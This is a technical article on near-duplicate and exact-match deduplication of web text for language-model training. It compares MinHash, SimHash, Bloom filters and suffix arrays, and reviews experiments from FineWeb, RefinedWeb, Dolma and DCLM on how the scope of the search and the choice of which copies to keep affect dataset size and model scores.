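Near-duplicate removal therefore thins out the syndicated copies in a topic burst and leaves the independent reports, so how much of the burst remains depends on how much of it was syndicated. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) provides an unusually complete count for American newspapers. Annotators grouped all the copies among front-page articles from randomly chosen days. The test sample contains 14,211 articles from two days in 1930 and one in 1974. Of these, 8,046 appeared only once, and the other 6,165 were copies of 1,236 stories.

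Removing every extra copy would leave 9,282 articles, or 65% of the sample, so an event with a typical amount of syndicated coverage would keep about two thirds of its articles. Deduplication removed a smaller share of the Armenian news crawl (22%).

### Duplicate clusters

A MinHash search finds pairs of matching documents, which dataset builders have to group before deleting anything. The grouping is usually transitive, so if A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one duplicate cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb and RefinedWeb both group documents this way and keep one document per cluster.

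Transitive clustering can group copies that direct comparison would miss. If two local papers each add 100 words of their own to the agency story, each version has a similarity of 0.80 to the original but only 0.66 to the other version. With FineWeb's setting, the two versions have a 42% chance of matching directly. If the original is also in the collection, each has a 92% chance of matching it, so the two versions will probably end up in the same cluster.

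The same rule can also join documents that have no text in common. For example, the editors of a 400-word live news page might repeatedly delete the oldest 30 words and add 30 new ones. Consecutive versions have a similarity of 0.86 and match 99% of the time. After 14 updates none of the original text is left, but a chain of matches still connects the first version to the fifteenth. Keeping only one version would discard most of the reporting. Checking each matched pair against a threshold of 0.8 would not help, because consecutive versions would all pass.

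The problem also arises with images. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates it with a picture of a cat that gradually changes into a dog. Each picture is a near-duplicate of the next, and there is no obvious place to divide the series. The system first forms clusters transitively, then splits some of them to correct errors. For text, Silcock and colleagues used *community detection*, which looks for groups with many internal links and few external ones. This can separate two large clusters joined by only a few false matches.

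Clusters of near-duplicates in web data range from pairs to hundreds of thousands of documents. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the open model of that name, examines clusters from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and some curated sources. It reports that small clusters often contained successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually consisted of standard text such as disclaimers or terms and conditions.

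RefinedWeb's eight largest clusters each contained hundreds of thousands of documents. They included cookie notices, requests to enable JavaScript and advertisements for unused domain names, and there is little reason to train a model on so many copies of these. But one cluster consisted of pages from the Metropolitan Opera's online shop, which had different main content but looked alike because of a large footer.

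### Menus and boilerplate

Boilerplate left in the text can make different pages look similar, as with the opera shop, or make copies of the same article look different. If two product pages have different 100-word descriptions and the same 1,000 words of boilerplate, their similarity is 0.83, and FineWeb's setting would match them 97% of the time. If two sites publish the same 400-word article, each with its own 300-word menu, the similarity of the pages is only 0.40, and the chance of a match is below 1%.

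Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, found that shared boilerplate caused most of the errors in a test on 1.6 billion pages from Google's crawler. The shingle method she tested kept 84 minimum hashes per page in six groups of 14, and counted two pages as near-duplicates if at least two groups matched. A human evaluator checked 1,910 of the pairs it found. About 92% of the pairs were of pages from the same site, and only 34% of those were correct, compared with 86% of pairs from different sites.

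Two databases, one of genetic sequences and one of historical records from the English county of Herefordshire, contributed 28% of a larger sample of matched pairs. The Herefordshire pages were 1,000 to 2,000 words long and typically differed in about 20 consecutive words, which held the important content. Every pair the evaluator checked from these databases was a false match. Two different database records would not be near-duplicates under any sensible definition, even one looser than Henzinger's.

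Extracting the main text before comparing pages should help find near-duplicates, provided the extraction works. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* describes a test on 186,819 pairs of pages that should have had the same content, because their sites listed the same main address for both. About 16% of the pairs had identical full text. After extraction with trafilatura, the tool used for FineWeb and RefinedWeb, 39% were identical, but another 27% now had no eight-word sequence in common.

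The researchers also reviewed the pairs whose similarity changed most after extraction. Comparing the full text almost always gave the right answer for these pairs, and trafilatura made the most mistakes of the four extraction tools. The pairs were chosen because the methods disagreed, so this result doesn't give trafilatura's overall error rate. It does show that a bad extraction can hide an obvious copy, for example when the tool takes the article from one page and a sidebar from the other.

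### SimHash

SimHash, which Moses Charikar developed in 2002, compresses a whole page into one short string of bits, and similar pages get similar strings. Most hash functions, by contrast, are designed to give very different results for inputs that differ by a single character.

The program breaks the page into features, such as words or phrases, and gives each a weight. It hashes every feature to a string of bits and keeps a running total for each bit position. A 1 adds the feature's weight to that position's total, and a 0 subtracts it. At the end, positive totals become 1 and negative totals become 0.

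Suppose "flood" has the four-bit hash 1011 and weight 2, "bridge" has 0110 and weight 2, and "closed" has 1100 and weight 1. The totals are 1, 1, 3 and −1, so the fingerprint is 1110. On a page with hundreds of words, replacing one barely changes the totals, so few bits flip.

Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested the method on 8 billion pages. They concluded that 64-bit fingerprints were long enough, and that allowing up to three differing bits reasonably balanced missed copies against false matches. Each fingerprint takes 8 bytes, compared with 24 for the shingle-based fingerprints they considered.

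There are 41,664 ways to flip exactly three bits of a 64-bit fingerprint. To find fingerprints that differ in up to three bits without trying every combination, Manku and colleagues divided each fingerprint into blocks. With four blocks, at least one must be identical, so the program can look up each block in a sorted table. But with 8 billion pages, a 16-bit block would match more than 100,000 fingerprints on average. With six blocks, at least three must be identical. Looking up every combination of three requires 20 tables, but each lookup returns only a few candidates.

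In Henzinger's comparison of SimHash and shingles, half of the pairs SimHash found were correct, against 38% for shingles. She gave each method 48 bytes per page and set SimHash's threshold so that both would find similar numbers of correct pairs. The two methods were about as accurate as each other on pairs from the same site, and also on pairs from different sites. SimHash was more accurate overall mainly because more of its pairs were from different sites, where both methods were usually right. Combining the methods raised the share of correct pairs to 79%, while still finding 79% as many correct pairs as shingles alone.

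Language-model developers mostly settled on MinHash. Khan and colleagues list GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose data pipelines used it. One practical advantage is that a dataset builder can choose a similarity threshold and calculate the expected error rate from the number and size of the bands.

### Smaller indexes

A MinHash program must store the bands of every document it has processed, so its index can become very large. LSHBloom, which Khan and colleagues developed, replaces this index with a set of *Bloom filters*. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program hashes it to several positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, the item is definitely new. If all are 1, the program has probably added the item before, although other items may have set those bits.

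LSHBloom uses one filter per band. For each new document, it reduces each band to a single number and looks it up in that band's filter. A hit in any filter marks the document as a duplicate. If each of the *b* filters has a false-positive rate of *p*, the chance that at least one gives a false hit is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*. Larger filters can make this chance as small as necessary.

Khan and colleagues tested LSHBloom on 39 million academic papers. It took 3 hours and used 11 gigabytes of disk space, whereas an ordinary MinHash index took over 37 hours and used more than 200 gigabytes. On a smaller set with known duplicates, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

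The savings at web scale are less certain. The paper projects that an ordinary index would take 278 terabytes for 5 billion documents and only 555 terabytes for 100 billion, which doesn't fit the linear growth it assumes. LSHBloom's Bloom filters also don't record which document set their bits, so the program can't find the earlier copy, check the match or build a cluster.

*FOLD* (2026) describes another method, for collections that keep growing. The program stores accepted documents in a graph that links each one to similar documents. When a new document arrives, the program follows these links to a limited set of likely matches. Like MinHash, it looks for documents with many shingles in common, so it should treat independent reports of one event in much the same way.

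### Matching by embedding

All of these methods depend on shared wording. Another approach uses a neural network to convert each document into an embedding and treats documents as duplicates if their embeddings are close enough. SemDeDup, a 2023 method, uses embeddings from a pretrained model to find documents with similar meanings. It can catch paraphrases that share hardly any shingles, but running a neural network on every document takes a lot of compute.

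Silcock and colleagues built their newspaper dataset, NEWS-COPY, to compare the two approaches. The complete dataset has 27,210 articles from 1920 to 1977 and 122,876 pairs of copies. Two articles count as copies if they come from the same original, even if an editor shortened one heavily or the scanning software garbled it. Separate articles about the same event do not count, nor do a story and its later update, nor articles that share a quotation.

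True copies in this dataset share surprisingly little wording. Their average similarity is 0.23 with five-word shingles, and 19% of the pairs share no ten-word sequence. Scattered scanning errors break many shingles, and editors' cuts reduce the overlap further. FineWeb's setting would match only about one in 9,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.23.

The researchers trained a network to give copies similar embeddings and other articles different ones. Many of the training pairs were difficult cases, with articles that overlapped but came from different originals. In a second version, another network read the closest pairs side by side and made the final decision on whether they were copies. The researchers scored each method with the Adjusted Rand Index, which measures how well two groupings agree. Perfect agreement scores 100, and a random grouping scores about 0.

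| Method | Score on NEWS-COPY |
|---|---|
| MinHash with ten hash functions | 73.7 |
| Direct comparison of shingles | 75.0 |
| General-purpose embeddings | 70.0 |
| Embeddings trained on copies | 91.5 |
| Trained embeddings, then a second network | 93.7 |

Ten hash functions is a small number, but using more would probably not have changed the result much, because direct comparison, which computes the shingle overlap exactly, scored only slightly higher. The general-purpose embeddings did worse than either, so the network's advantage came from training it specifically to recognise copies.

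The trained network was slower than hashing but still practical. It processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, while hashing took less than 4 hours, mostly on ordinary processors. To catch noisy copies, the researchers ran the hashing with a very loose setting of 15 bands of 2 hashes each. The hashing groups averaged 11.6 articles, compared with 6.4 for the network and 6.3 in the hand-labelled data, and the researchers suspected that false matches had inflated the hashing groups.

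Such a loose setting is riskier during a topic burst. Two independent 400-word reports that share a 20-word quotation would match about 0.6% of the time. In a burst of 500 such reports, each would match about three others on average, and transitive clustering could merge much of the coverage into one cluster.

The newspapers' scanning errors make NEWS-COPY an unusually hard test for hashing. The researchers therefore also tried both methods on RealNews, about 13 million online news articles from a Common Crawl snapshot. The network placed 902,019 articles in duplicate groups, compared with 81,994 for hashing. Part of the difference comes from the stricter hashing settings used this time, ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8. In samples of the groups that only one method found, about 20% of the network's groups were wrong, compared with 44% of the hashing groups.

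Many of the network's mistakes on RealNews involved updated versions of a story. On NEWS-COPY, it also wrongly matched different articles about the same event and articles that shared a quotation. These documents make up a topic burst, so embedding-based deduplication can remove articles from a burst that MinHash would usually keep. Loosening the threshold removes more of them, along with any details found only in the removed articles.

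## Exact matching of URLs, lines and passages

MinHash and embeddings compare whole documents, so they usually miss a passage that two otherwise different pages share. For example, if two 1,000-word articles quote the same 200-word statement, their similarity is 0.11, and FineWeb's setting would almost never match them. A program has to look for identical text in units smaller than a document to find such passages.

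Dataset builders look for exact matches at several levels, from a page's URL down to any run of characters above a minimum length. Coarse matching takes little computing power and finds repeated captures and plain copies. Finer matching also finds quotations, menus and licences, but it takes more computing power, and removing these passages can damage the text around them.

### Addresses

The method that needs the least computation compares only URLs. A program first rewrites each URL in a standard form, because different spellings can lead to the same page. *BUbiNG* (Boldi, Marino and colleagues, 2016) describes a crawler that decodes characters that didn't need encoding, so "%7E", for instance, becomes "~". In a test on FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues converted every URL to lower case. This treats /Report and /report as one address, although some servers return different pages for them.

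URL matching finds repeat captures of a page even when its text has changed too much for MinHash to match them. Removing these captures is sometimes a mistake. For example, a newspaper's home page keeps the same URL while its headlines change every day, so keeping only one capture per URL discards the headlines from all the other days.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset behind earlier Olmo models, reports that removing repeated URLs discarded 53.2% of documents, and removing identical texts then discarded 14.9% of the rest. In the FineWeb test, the team had 20 trillion tokens left after removing near-duplicates within each snapshot. Keeping one document per URL removed 71.5% of those tokens, but models trained on the smaller dataset were no better.

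Penedo and colleagues, who developed RefinedWeb, had to split the crawl into 100 parts and deduplicate each one separately. To remove pages repeated across parts, they took the URLs they had kept in each finished part and removed them from all later parts.

### Whole documents

*The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes the simplest way to find identical documents by hashing. A program hashes each document in turn, keeps a set of the hashes so far, and removes any document whose hash is already in the set. The developers ran this step before fuzzy matching, which would have found most of the same copies but used far more memory and computation.

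The hashes must be long enough to avoid accidental matches. For Olmo 3, 38.7 billion documents reached this stage. With that many different documents, 64-bit hashes would produce about 40 accidental matches. *Olmo 3* used 128-bit hashes, which make even one extremely unlikely.

To catch copies with trivial changes, BUbiNG strips HTML attributes, digits and dates before hashing, so two captures of a page match if only the visitor counter differs. The same rule would treat two price lists as duplicates if they differed only in their prices.

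### Lines and paragraphs

Exact matching also works on parts of documents. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) report in *GneissWeb* that the builders of C4, an early web dataset, kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence span. Dolma's builders removed repeated paragraphs, such as the byline under every article by the same author. This step discarded 18.7% of paragraphs, and they left it until last because removing paragraphs can interfere with later analysis of the content.

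Keeping only one copy of every line can go too far. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tested three versions on the same 20 trillion tokens:

- Keeping one random copy of each line removed 77.8% of the tokens.
- Applying this only to lines of at least ten words, and then dropping documents with fewer than three sentences left, removed 85%.
- Keeping one copy of each three-line span, with all numbers treated as zero, removed 80.9%.

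None of these produced better models than removing near-duplicates within each snapshot, so the team used none of them.

Wang and colleagues therefore let the number of copies depend on a passage's frequency and length. They split documents at paragraph, line and sentence breaks, and join pieces shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows. Except in code, they replace numbers with a placeholder before hashing, so "Page 3 of 12" matches "Page 4 of 9". For a passage of *L* characters that occurs *C* times, they initially keep

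*T* = 1 + (*C* × 0.97^(*C* − 1) − 1) × max(0, 1 − *L*/512)

copies, rounded up. If a passage occurs ten times, they keep six copies if it has 128 characters but only two if it has 448. If it occurs 1,000 times, they keep one copy at either length.

### Suffix arrays

Hashing lines or paragraphs finds repeated text only if the breaks fall in the same places in each copy. If one site prints a quotation as its own paragraph and another joins it to the preceding paragraph, the hashes differ. A *suffix array* can be used to find repeated text wherever it starts and ends.

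The program joins all the documents into one long text. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end, so a text of 11 letters has 11 suffixes. The program sorts the suffixes alphabetically and counts how many letters each one shares with its neighbour, starting from the first letter. For "abracadabra", the result is:

| Sorted suffix | Starts at letter | Opening letters shared with the row above |
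|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | – |
| abra | 8 | 1 |
| abracadabra | 1 | 4 |
| acadabra | 4 | 1 |
| adabra | 6 | 1 |
| bra | 9 | 0 |
| bracadabra | 2 | 3 |
| cadabra | 5 | 0 |
| dabra | 7 | 0 |
| ra | 10 | 0 |
| racadabra | 3 | 2 |

With a threshold of three letters, the program marks "abra" at letters 1–4 and 8–11 of "abracadabra". It also marks "bra" at 2–4 and 9–11, then merges these runs into the longer ones that contain them. Deleting every marked run leaves "cad", while keeping the first copy of "abra" leaves "abracad".

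Because the suffixes are sorted alphabetically, comparing neighbours is enough to find repeated passages. If a passage occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, and so does every suffix between them.

In practice, the program works on tokens or bytes and stores only the starting positions. Even so, the array for the 350-gigabyte C4 dataset takes 1.5 terabytes, according to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), which introduced a widely used version of the method. Builders of larger datasets usually split them into parts and search each part separately, which misses a repeated passage if each copy is in a different part.

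RefinedWeb and GneissWeb both use a threshold of 50 tokens. At this length, suffix arrays and MinHash miss different kinds of copies. If another site adds 200 words to a 400-word agency story, FineWeb's MinHash setting misses the copy more often than not, while a suffix array finds the whole story as one repeated run. But if an editor changes 20 of the story's words at regular intervals, the unchanged runs are only about 18 words long, and a 50-token threshold misses them all. MinHash may still find that copy. It is also better at finding form letters and licences that differ only in names, if the names are close enough together to break up the long runs.

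### Bloom filters and order of arrival

The Nordic Pile's method stores a 16-byte hash for every distinct document, which would take 205 gigabytes for the 12.8 billion distinct documents in the Olmo 3 pool. A Bloom filter, the row of bits that LSHBloom uses, needs much less space but sometimes wrongly flags a new item as already seen.

Suppose the filter has *m* bits and the program has added *n* items, setting *k* bits for each. Each of these *kn* settings misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the bit is still 0 with a probability of about e^(−*kn*/*m*). A new item counts as a duplicate if all *k* of its bits are already 1, which happens with a probability of about

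(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter's false-positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))^7, or 0.8%. A filter this accurate would need 16 gigabytes for the Olmo 3 documents. The rate rises to 14% if there are twice as many items as expected, and to 40% if there are three times as many. Nobody can predict how many URLs a crawler will discover, so Boldi and colleagues advise against using a Bloom filter to track them.

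How much false positives matter depends on what the program looks up. If it looks up whole documents, a false-positive rate of 0.8% can delete 8 in every 1,000 new documents. Khan and colleagues describe a variant for Dolma that splits paragraphs into short word sequences and looks up each one. If a builder removes a paragraph only when most of its sequences are already in the filter, a few false positives do no harm.

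*Data Portraits* (2023) describes a Bloom filter built from the Pile, a training dataset, and tested on new text from the *New York Times*. False hits occurred at a rate of 0.07%, slightly below the intended 0.1%, and never in consecutive sequences. *FLUX* compares six false-positive rates between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹. Raising the rate considerably did not change how much data survived, but at some point the filter became too coarse and began to delete unique text. By the standard formula, a Bloom filter needs about 62 bits per item for a rate of 10⁻¹³ and about 10 for a rate of 1%.

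A Bloom filter keeps whichever copy arrives first, because it does not store earlier documents to compare with the new one. If a local paper's reprint comes before the news agency's original, the filter removes the original. Shuffling the documents before filtering makes the choice of copy random.

Order also affects how much damage the filter does. Suppose one page contains only a five-paragraph article, and another has the same article followed by five paragraphs of commentary. If a paragraph filter receives the longer page first, it keeps that page whole and deletes the shorter one. If it receives the shorter page first, it keeps that page but removes the article from the longer one, leaving the commentary without the text it discusses.

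Pipelines that compare documents directly allow a more careful choice of which document to keep. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's developers rank the two documents in each matching pair by source and quality and remove the lower-ranked one.

### Cutting, masking and dropping

Once a program has found a repeated passage, the dataset's builder must decide what to do with it. Suppose 500 independent 400-word reports of a flood all quote the same 60-word statement by the mayor. The statement is about 80 tokens long, which exceeds RefinedWeb's threshold.

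Cutting removes the statement but leaves the text around it. The words "The mayor said" may then be followed by an unrelated sentence, and the model learns to predict that sequence. RefinedWeb's procedure cuts every copy, so the statement would disappear from the data. Emami Gohari and colleagues keep the first copy in each part of the dataset, which leaves at least one report intact and gaps in the others.

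With *loss masking*, the repeated passage stays in the text, but the model's predictions within it don't count towards the loss. The model can still use the passage to predict what follows, but it doesn't learn to predict the masked tokens. Processing those tokens takes as much computation as before.

The builder can also drop whole documents. Penedo and colleagues tested dropping every document that contains a repeated passage, and dropping only those in which more than 20% of the text is repeated. The first rule would delete all 500 flood reports, while the second would keep them because the statement makes up only 15% of each. But the second rule would also leave up to 1,000 repeated words in a 5,000-word document.

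Some pipelines have extra rules to avoid leaving fragments. Wang and colleagues delete a run of repeated pieces only if it is at least 100 characters long, so a short repeated line between two unique paragraphs stays. The *Olmo 3* team instead deletes a whole span if it begins and ends with repeated 500-byte sequences and these cover at least 80% of it. This removes the scraps that would be left between cuts, along with some text that occurs nowhere else.

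### Which method produces better models?

For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens for each combination of deduplication methods, and averaged the models' scores on three language tasks. The average score was 43.51 without deduplication and 46.57 with MinHash alone.

| Treatment of repeated passages | Exact matching alone | MinHash, then exact matching |
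|---|---|---|
| Mask them | 45.84 | 46.28 |
| Cut them | 47.24 | 47.11 |
| Drop documents over 20% repeated | 47.97 | 47.25 |
| Drop documents with any repeated passage | 47.77 | 47.86 |

MinHash alone scored lower than cutting or dropping, and adding it to either made little difference. Masking did worst, perhaps because the masked tokens used up part of the training budget. The scores come from small models trained on an early version of the dataset, with no measure of variation between runs, so the differences of a few tenths may be noise.

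The team nevertheless chose MinHash followed by cutting. MinHash shrank the data by nearly 40% before the suffix-array search, which needs more compute, and dropping documents would have made it harder to reach their target of 5 trillion tokens.

In a larger comparison in 2026, Wang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from differently processed versions of FineWeb-Edu and averaged their scores across eight benchmarks.

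| Processing | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 905 billion | 52.90 |
| A variable number of copies, without MinHash | – | 52.92 |

Here too, removing repeated passages helped more than MinHash, and running MinHash first barely changed the score. Keeping a variable number of copies worked better than keeping one, but beat suffix arrays by only about 0.1 points. On web pages containing code, keeping a variable number raised the average on five benchmarks from 37.98 without deduplication to 41.40, while removing only about 11% of the tokens.

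Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) compared Bloom filters with combined pipelines in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens and tested them on nine benchmarks. Whole-document hashing with MinHash scored 48.20, and adding a search for repeated passages raised this to 49.15. Two versions of a Bloom filter scored 47.83 and 49.22.

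Both filters looked up 13-token sequences, first to identify repeated paragraphs and then to remove documents with too many of them. The only difference was that the better version added a removed document's new sequences to the filter and the other did not. This made a difference of 1.39 points, whereas the best filter and the best combined pipeline were only 0.07 points apart.

Gowtham and colleagues credit Bloom filters with improving MinHash, but none of their four pipelines combined the two. Their search for repeated passages was unusually strict. It flagged a document for sharing even one 13-token sequence with another, so two independent reports with the same 20-word quotation would match. The researchers chose the Bloom filter for their final pipeline, partly because it needs little memory.

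### Pipelines that combine the methods

Several recent open datasets use fuzzy matching and then exact matching within documents. *CCI4.0* (2025), which describes a bilingual dataset, reports a fuzzy search followed by a suffix-array tool with a length threshold of 800 and a minimum document length of 35 words. The developers chose these high settings to avoid removing too much from short texts.

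The pipeline for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3, has three stages. The first stage removes identical documents, initially within each of the 104 snapshots and then across all of them. The pass within snapshots removed 24% of the original 38.7 billion documents, and the pass across snapshots removed another 43%.

The second stage used MinHash with 26 bands of 11 hashes, which finds about 90% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. To check the resulting clusters, the team compared every pair of documents in clusters of fewer than 500 and used a stricter MinHash setting, with 200 bands of 31 hashes, for larger ones. They kept the most recently crawled document from each final cluster, which left 9.8 billion documents.

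The third stage uses suffix arrays to find repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. It removed 14% of the text but only about 1% of the documents, so most of what it deleted was boilerplate and other shared text inside pages that stayed. According to the report's main text, at least one copy of each passage stayed in the dataset, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence. If every occurrence was removed, a standard licence or a widely quoted speech could disappear from the dataset entirely.

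## How widely to compare and which copy to keep

A dataset builder removing near-duplicates has to decide how widely to compare documents and what to keep from each duplicate cluster. A program can compare a document with the others in its file, in its snapshot or in the whole collection. From each cluster, the builder can keep, for example, a random copy, the newest, the best or several. Both decisions change how much weight a text gets in training.

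### The scope of the search

Searching a whole collection finds the most copies, but many builders search separate parts, or *shards*, to save memory and divide the work among machines. One copy of a document can then remain in each shard.

Suppose a text has *c* copies and a program assigns them at random to *N* shards. A given shard receives none of them with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*c*, so the expected number of survivors is

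*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*c*).

The table applies this to three invented texts, assuming that the program finds every match within its scope.

| Text | Copies | Left by one search of everything | Left by searching each of 96 snapshots | Left by searching 100 random shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency story on 50 sites in one month | 50 | 1 | 1 | about 40 |
| Page captured unchanged in every snapshot | 96 | 1 | 96 | about 62 |
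| Cookie notice found throughout the crawl | 200,000 | 1 | 96 | 100 |

Every scope removes nearly all the cookie notices. Searching within snapshots also removes the month's reprints but keeps every later capture of a page. Searching within random shards leaves many copies of both the reprints and the later captures. Searching within small files would achieve very little. If pages were assigned at random to 1,000 files, about 49 of the 50 copies of the agency story would survive.

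A measured duplication rate depends on the size of the pool. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran a Bloom filter with the same settings on pools of different sizes. The filter removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion.

Scope also matters when a collection combines several sources. RedPajama, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, includes Common Crawl pages, code, books, Wikipedia and C4. C4 itself comes from a Common Crawl snapshot, so the same article can appear in two sources. Deduplicating each source separately would leave both copies.

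SlimPajama is a 627-billion-token version of RedPajama with short documents removed, as well as near-duplicates within and between sources. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) report in *SlimPajama-DC* that duplicates made up 64% of the Common Crawl text and 46% of the code by size, but under 3% of the books, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. The search across sources used up to 1.4 terabytes of memory.

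The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 330 billion tokens each. The best SlimPajama mixture averaged 40.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for a RedPajama model, and the researchers partly credited deduplication across sources. But deduplication also reduced Common Crawl's share of the data from 73% to 52%. Six mixtures of SlimPajama's sources scored between 37.6 and 40.0, so the choice of mixture alone could produce a two-point gap. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of removing duplicates between sources.

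### The FineWeb experiment

Penedo and colleagues tested scope more directly when they built FineWeb, beginning with the 36 trillion tokens that had passed their basic filters. They assumed more deduplication would be better, so they first used MinHash to search all 96 snapshots for near-duplicates. They started with the newest snapshot, from late 2023, and worked backwards, removing documents that matched another in the same snapshot or a newer one. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their data, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total.

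The team compared versions of the dataset by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each and averaging their scores on eight benchmarks, which covered common sense, science questions and general knowledge. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained two models per version, with different random samples and starting values. Models trained on the 4-trillion-token version did little better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than a model trained on RefinedWeb.

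The team then examined 2013-48, one of the oldest snapshots, from late 2013. The global search had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed data on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that data and another on the data the global search had kept. Each model trained on 28 billion tokens, according to Hugging Face's longer account of the project.

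The model trained on the removed data did better. The team looked at the texts and found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the kept portion. They describe this portion as 10% of the snapshot, although the token counts imply about 6%.

Finally, they deduplicated each snapshot separately with the same MinHash settings. This left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many as global deduplication had left, and models trained on a sample of them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb.

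### Why did the wider search do worse?

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing enormous clusters of duplicates, such as cookie notices. Deduplicating each snapshot separately already removes these clusters. Deduplicating across all snapshots also reduces texts with fewer than about 100 copies to a single copy. This gives more weight to pages with no match in any other snapshot, which tend to be worse.

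The 2013-48 snapshot shows how large this shift can be. Deduplicating it on its own would leave roughly 200 billion tokens, and the 31 billion without a newer match would make up about 15% of them. After the global search, only those 31 billion remain. That is still about three-quarters of what the average snapshot contributes to the final dataset, which is about 42 billion tokens.

Repetition can't explain the result for 2013-48, because the team had removed near-duplicates from both portions. But the test covers only one old snapshot. Its unmatched pages had no close copy in more than 90 newer snapshots, so many had probably disappeared from the web or changed completely, whereas an unmatched page in a recent snapshot may simply be new. The global search mainly changed the proportions of better and worse texts in the dataset rather than deleting the better ones altogether, because most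 of those should still have had a copy in a newer snapshot.

The training runs may have been too short to show the benefits of a global search. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A random sample of 350 billion tokens from these would contain each text only 1.75 times on average, and a sample of 1 trillion would contain it five times. With so little repetition, a global search could hardly help, though it might in a much longer run. This could explain why the global version had no advantage, but not why it did worse than the version deduplicated by snapshot.

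A change in the mix of dates is a less likely explanation. The global search removed more from old snapshots, which shifted the data towards recent ones. Hugging Face trained two models on each snapshot, 192 in total, and found that quality varied widely and that the last few snapshots performed well. More recent text should therefore have raised the global version's score.

False matches could have caused the search to remove good text that has no true copy elsewhere. A document compared with 96 snapshots has many more chances to match something that isn't a copy, and transitive clustering can link such matches into long chains. The experiment doesn't show how often these mistaken removals happened.

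Weak filtering is probably part of the explanation. Hugging Face says that better filters might remove much of the poor text that a global search disproportionately keeps. In two old snapshots, its team found that repeated lines made up about 1% of the characters after the global search and about half that after separate searches. They used such differences to design new filters, and added the best three to FineWeb.

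An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They deduplicated a tenth of their crawl data with a Bloom filter, applied a strict quality classifier and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. They deduplicated one version of the data across the whole pool and another separately within each of 32 shards. The table shows scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25, and on a group of 22 tasks scaled so that guessing scores 0.

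| Search | MMLU | 22 tasks | Projected size of full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 27.1 | 41.7 | 1.3 trillion tokens |
| 32 shards | 26.3 | 40.6 | 3.9 trillion tokens |

Here the wider search did slightly better, although it would leave only a third as much data. The differences are small and could be noise, and both MMLU scores are close to chance. The pool was also smaller than FineWeb's. Still, the large penalty that Penedo and colleagues found didn't appear when a strong quality filter followed deduplication.

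FineWeb's benchmarks may also understate the value of some pages that a global search favours. For example, a local newspaper's own report on a 2013 council election might have no later copy, but it would do little to help a model answer questions about science or common sense. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to test knowledge of particular news events, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such reports are worth keeping.

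### Near-duplicates in DCLM-Baseline

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline by splitting about 70 terabytes of text into 100 shards and running a Bloom filter on each. They also checked how many near-duplicates remained in finished datasets by running a MinHash search across all of DCLM-Baseline and several other datasets and counting the documents it would remove.

| Dataset | Earlier deduplication | Shards | Documents a global search would remove |
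|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Bloom filter for near-duplicates | 100 | 85% |
| Reconstruction of RefinedWeb | MinHash and suffix arrays | 16 | 45% |
| Dolma, without empty documents | Bloom filter for exact copies | 1 | 36% |
| RefinedWeb as released | MinHash and suffix arrays | 1 (inferred) | 0% |

A removal rate of 85% for DCLM-Baseline's 3.2 billion documents means nearly seven documents per cluster on average. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, the best result at the time for a model with open training data.

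The researchers conjecture that duplicates may only do harm in large numbers, or that deduplicating the whole collection may remove so many high-quality documents that it cancels out the benefit. They left both conjectures for future work. DCLM-Baseline shows that a dataset with many near-duplicates can produce a strong model, but a globally deduplicated version might have produced a better one.

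The result for 2013-48 gives some support to the second conjecture, since the text that the global search removed from that snapshot was better than the text it kept. However, the released version of RefinedWeb has no near-duplicates that a global search can find, and models trained on it were as good as those trained on FineWeb's 20 trillion tokens. Keeping only one copy of each text therefore does not by itself make a dataset poor.

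One possible reason is that a dataset without repeats can still over-represent widely copied texts. In a random 1% sample of a crawl, a text with 50 copies is about 40 times as likely to appear as a text with one. Deduplicating the sample removes repeats but not this advantage. If the released RefinedWeb came from such a sample, its good documents would have kept much of the extra weight they gained from being copied.

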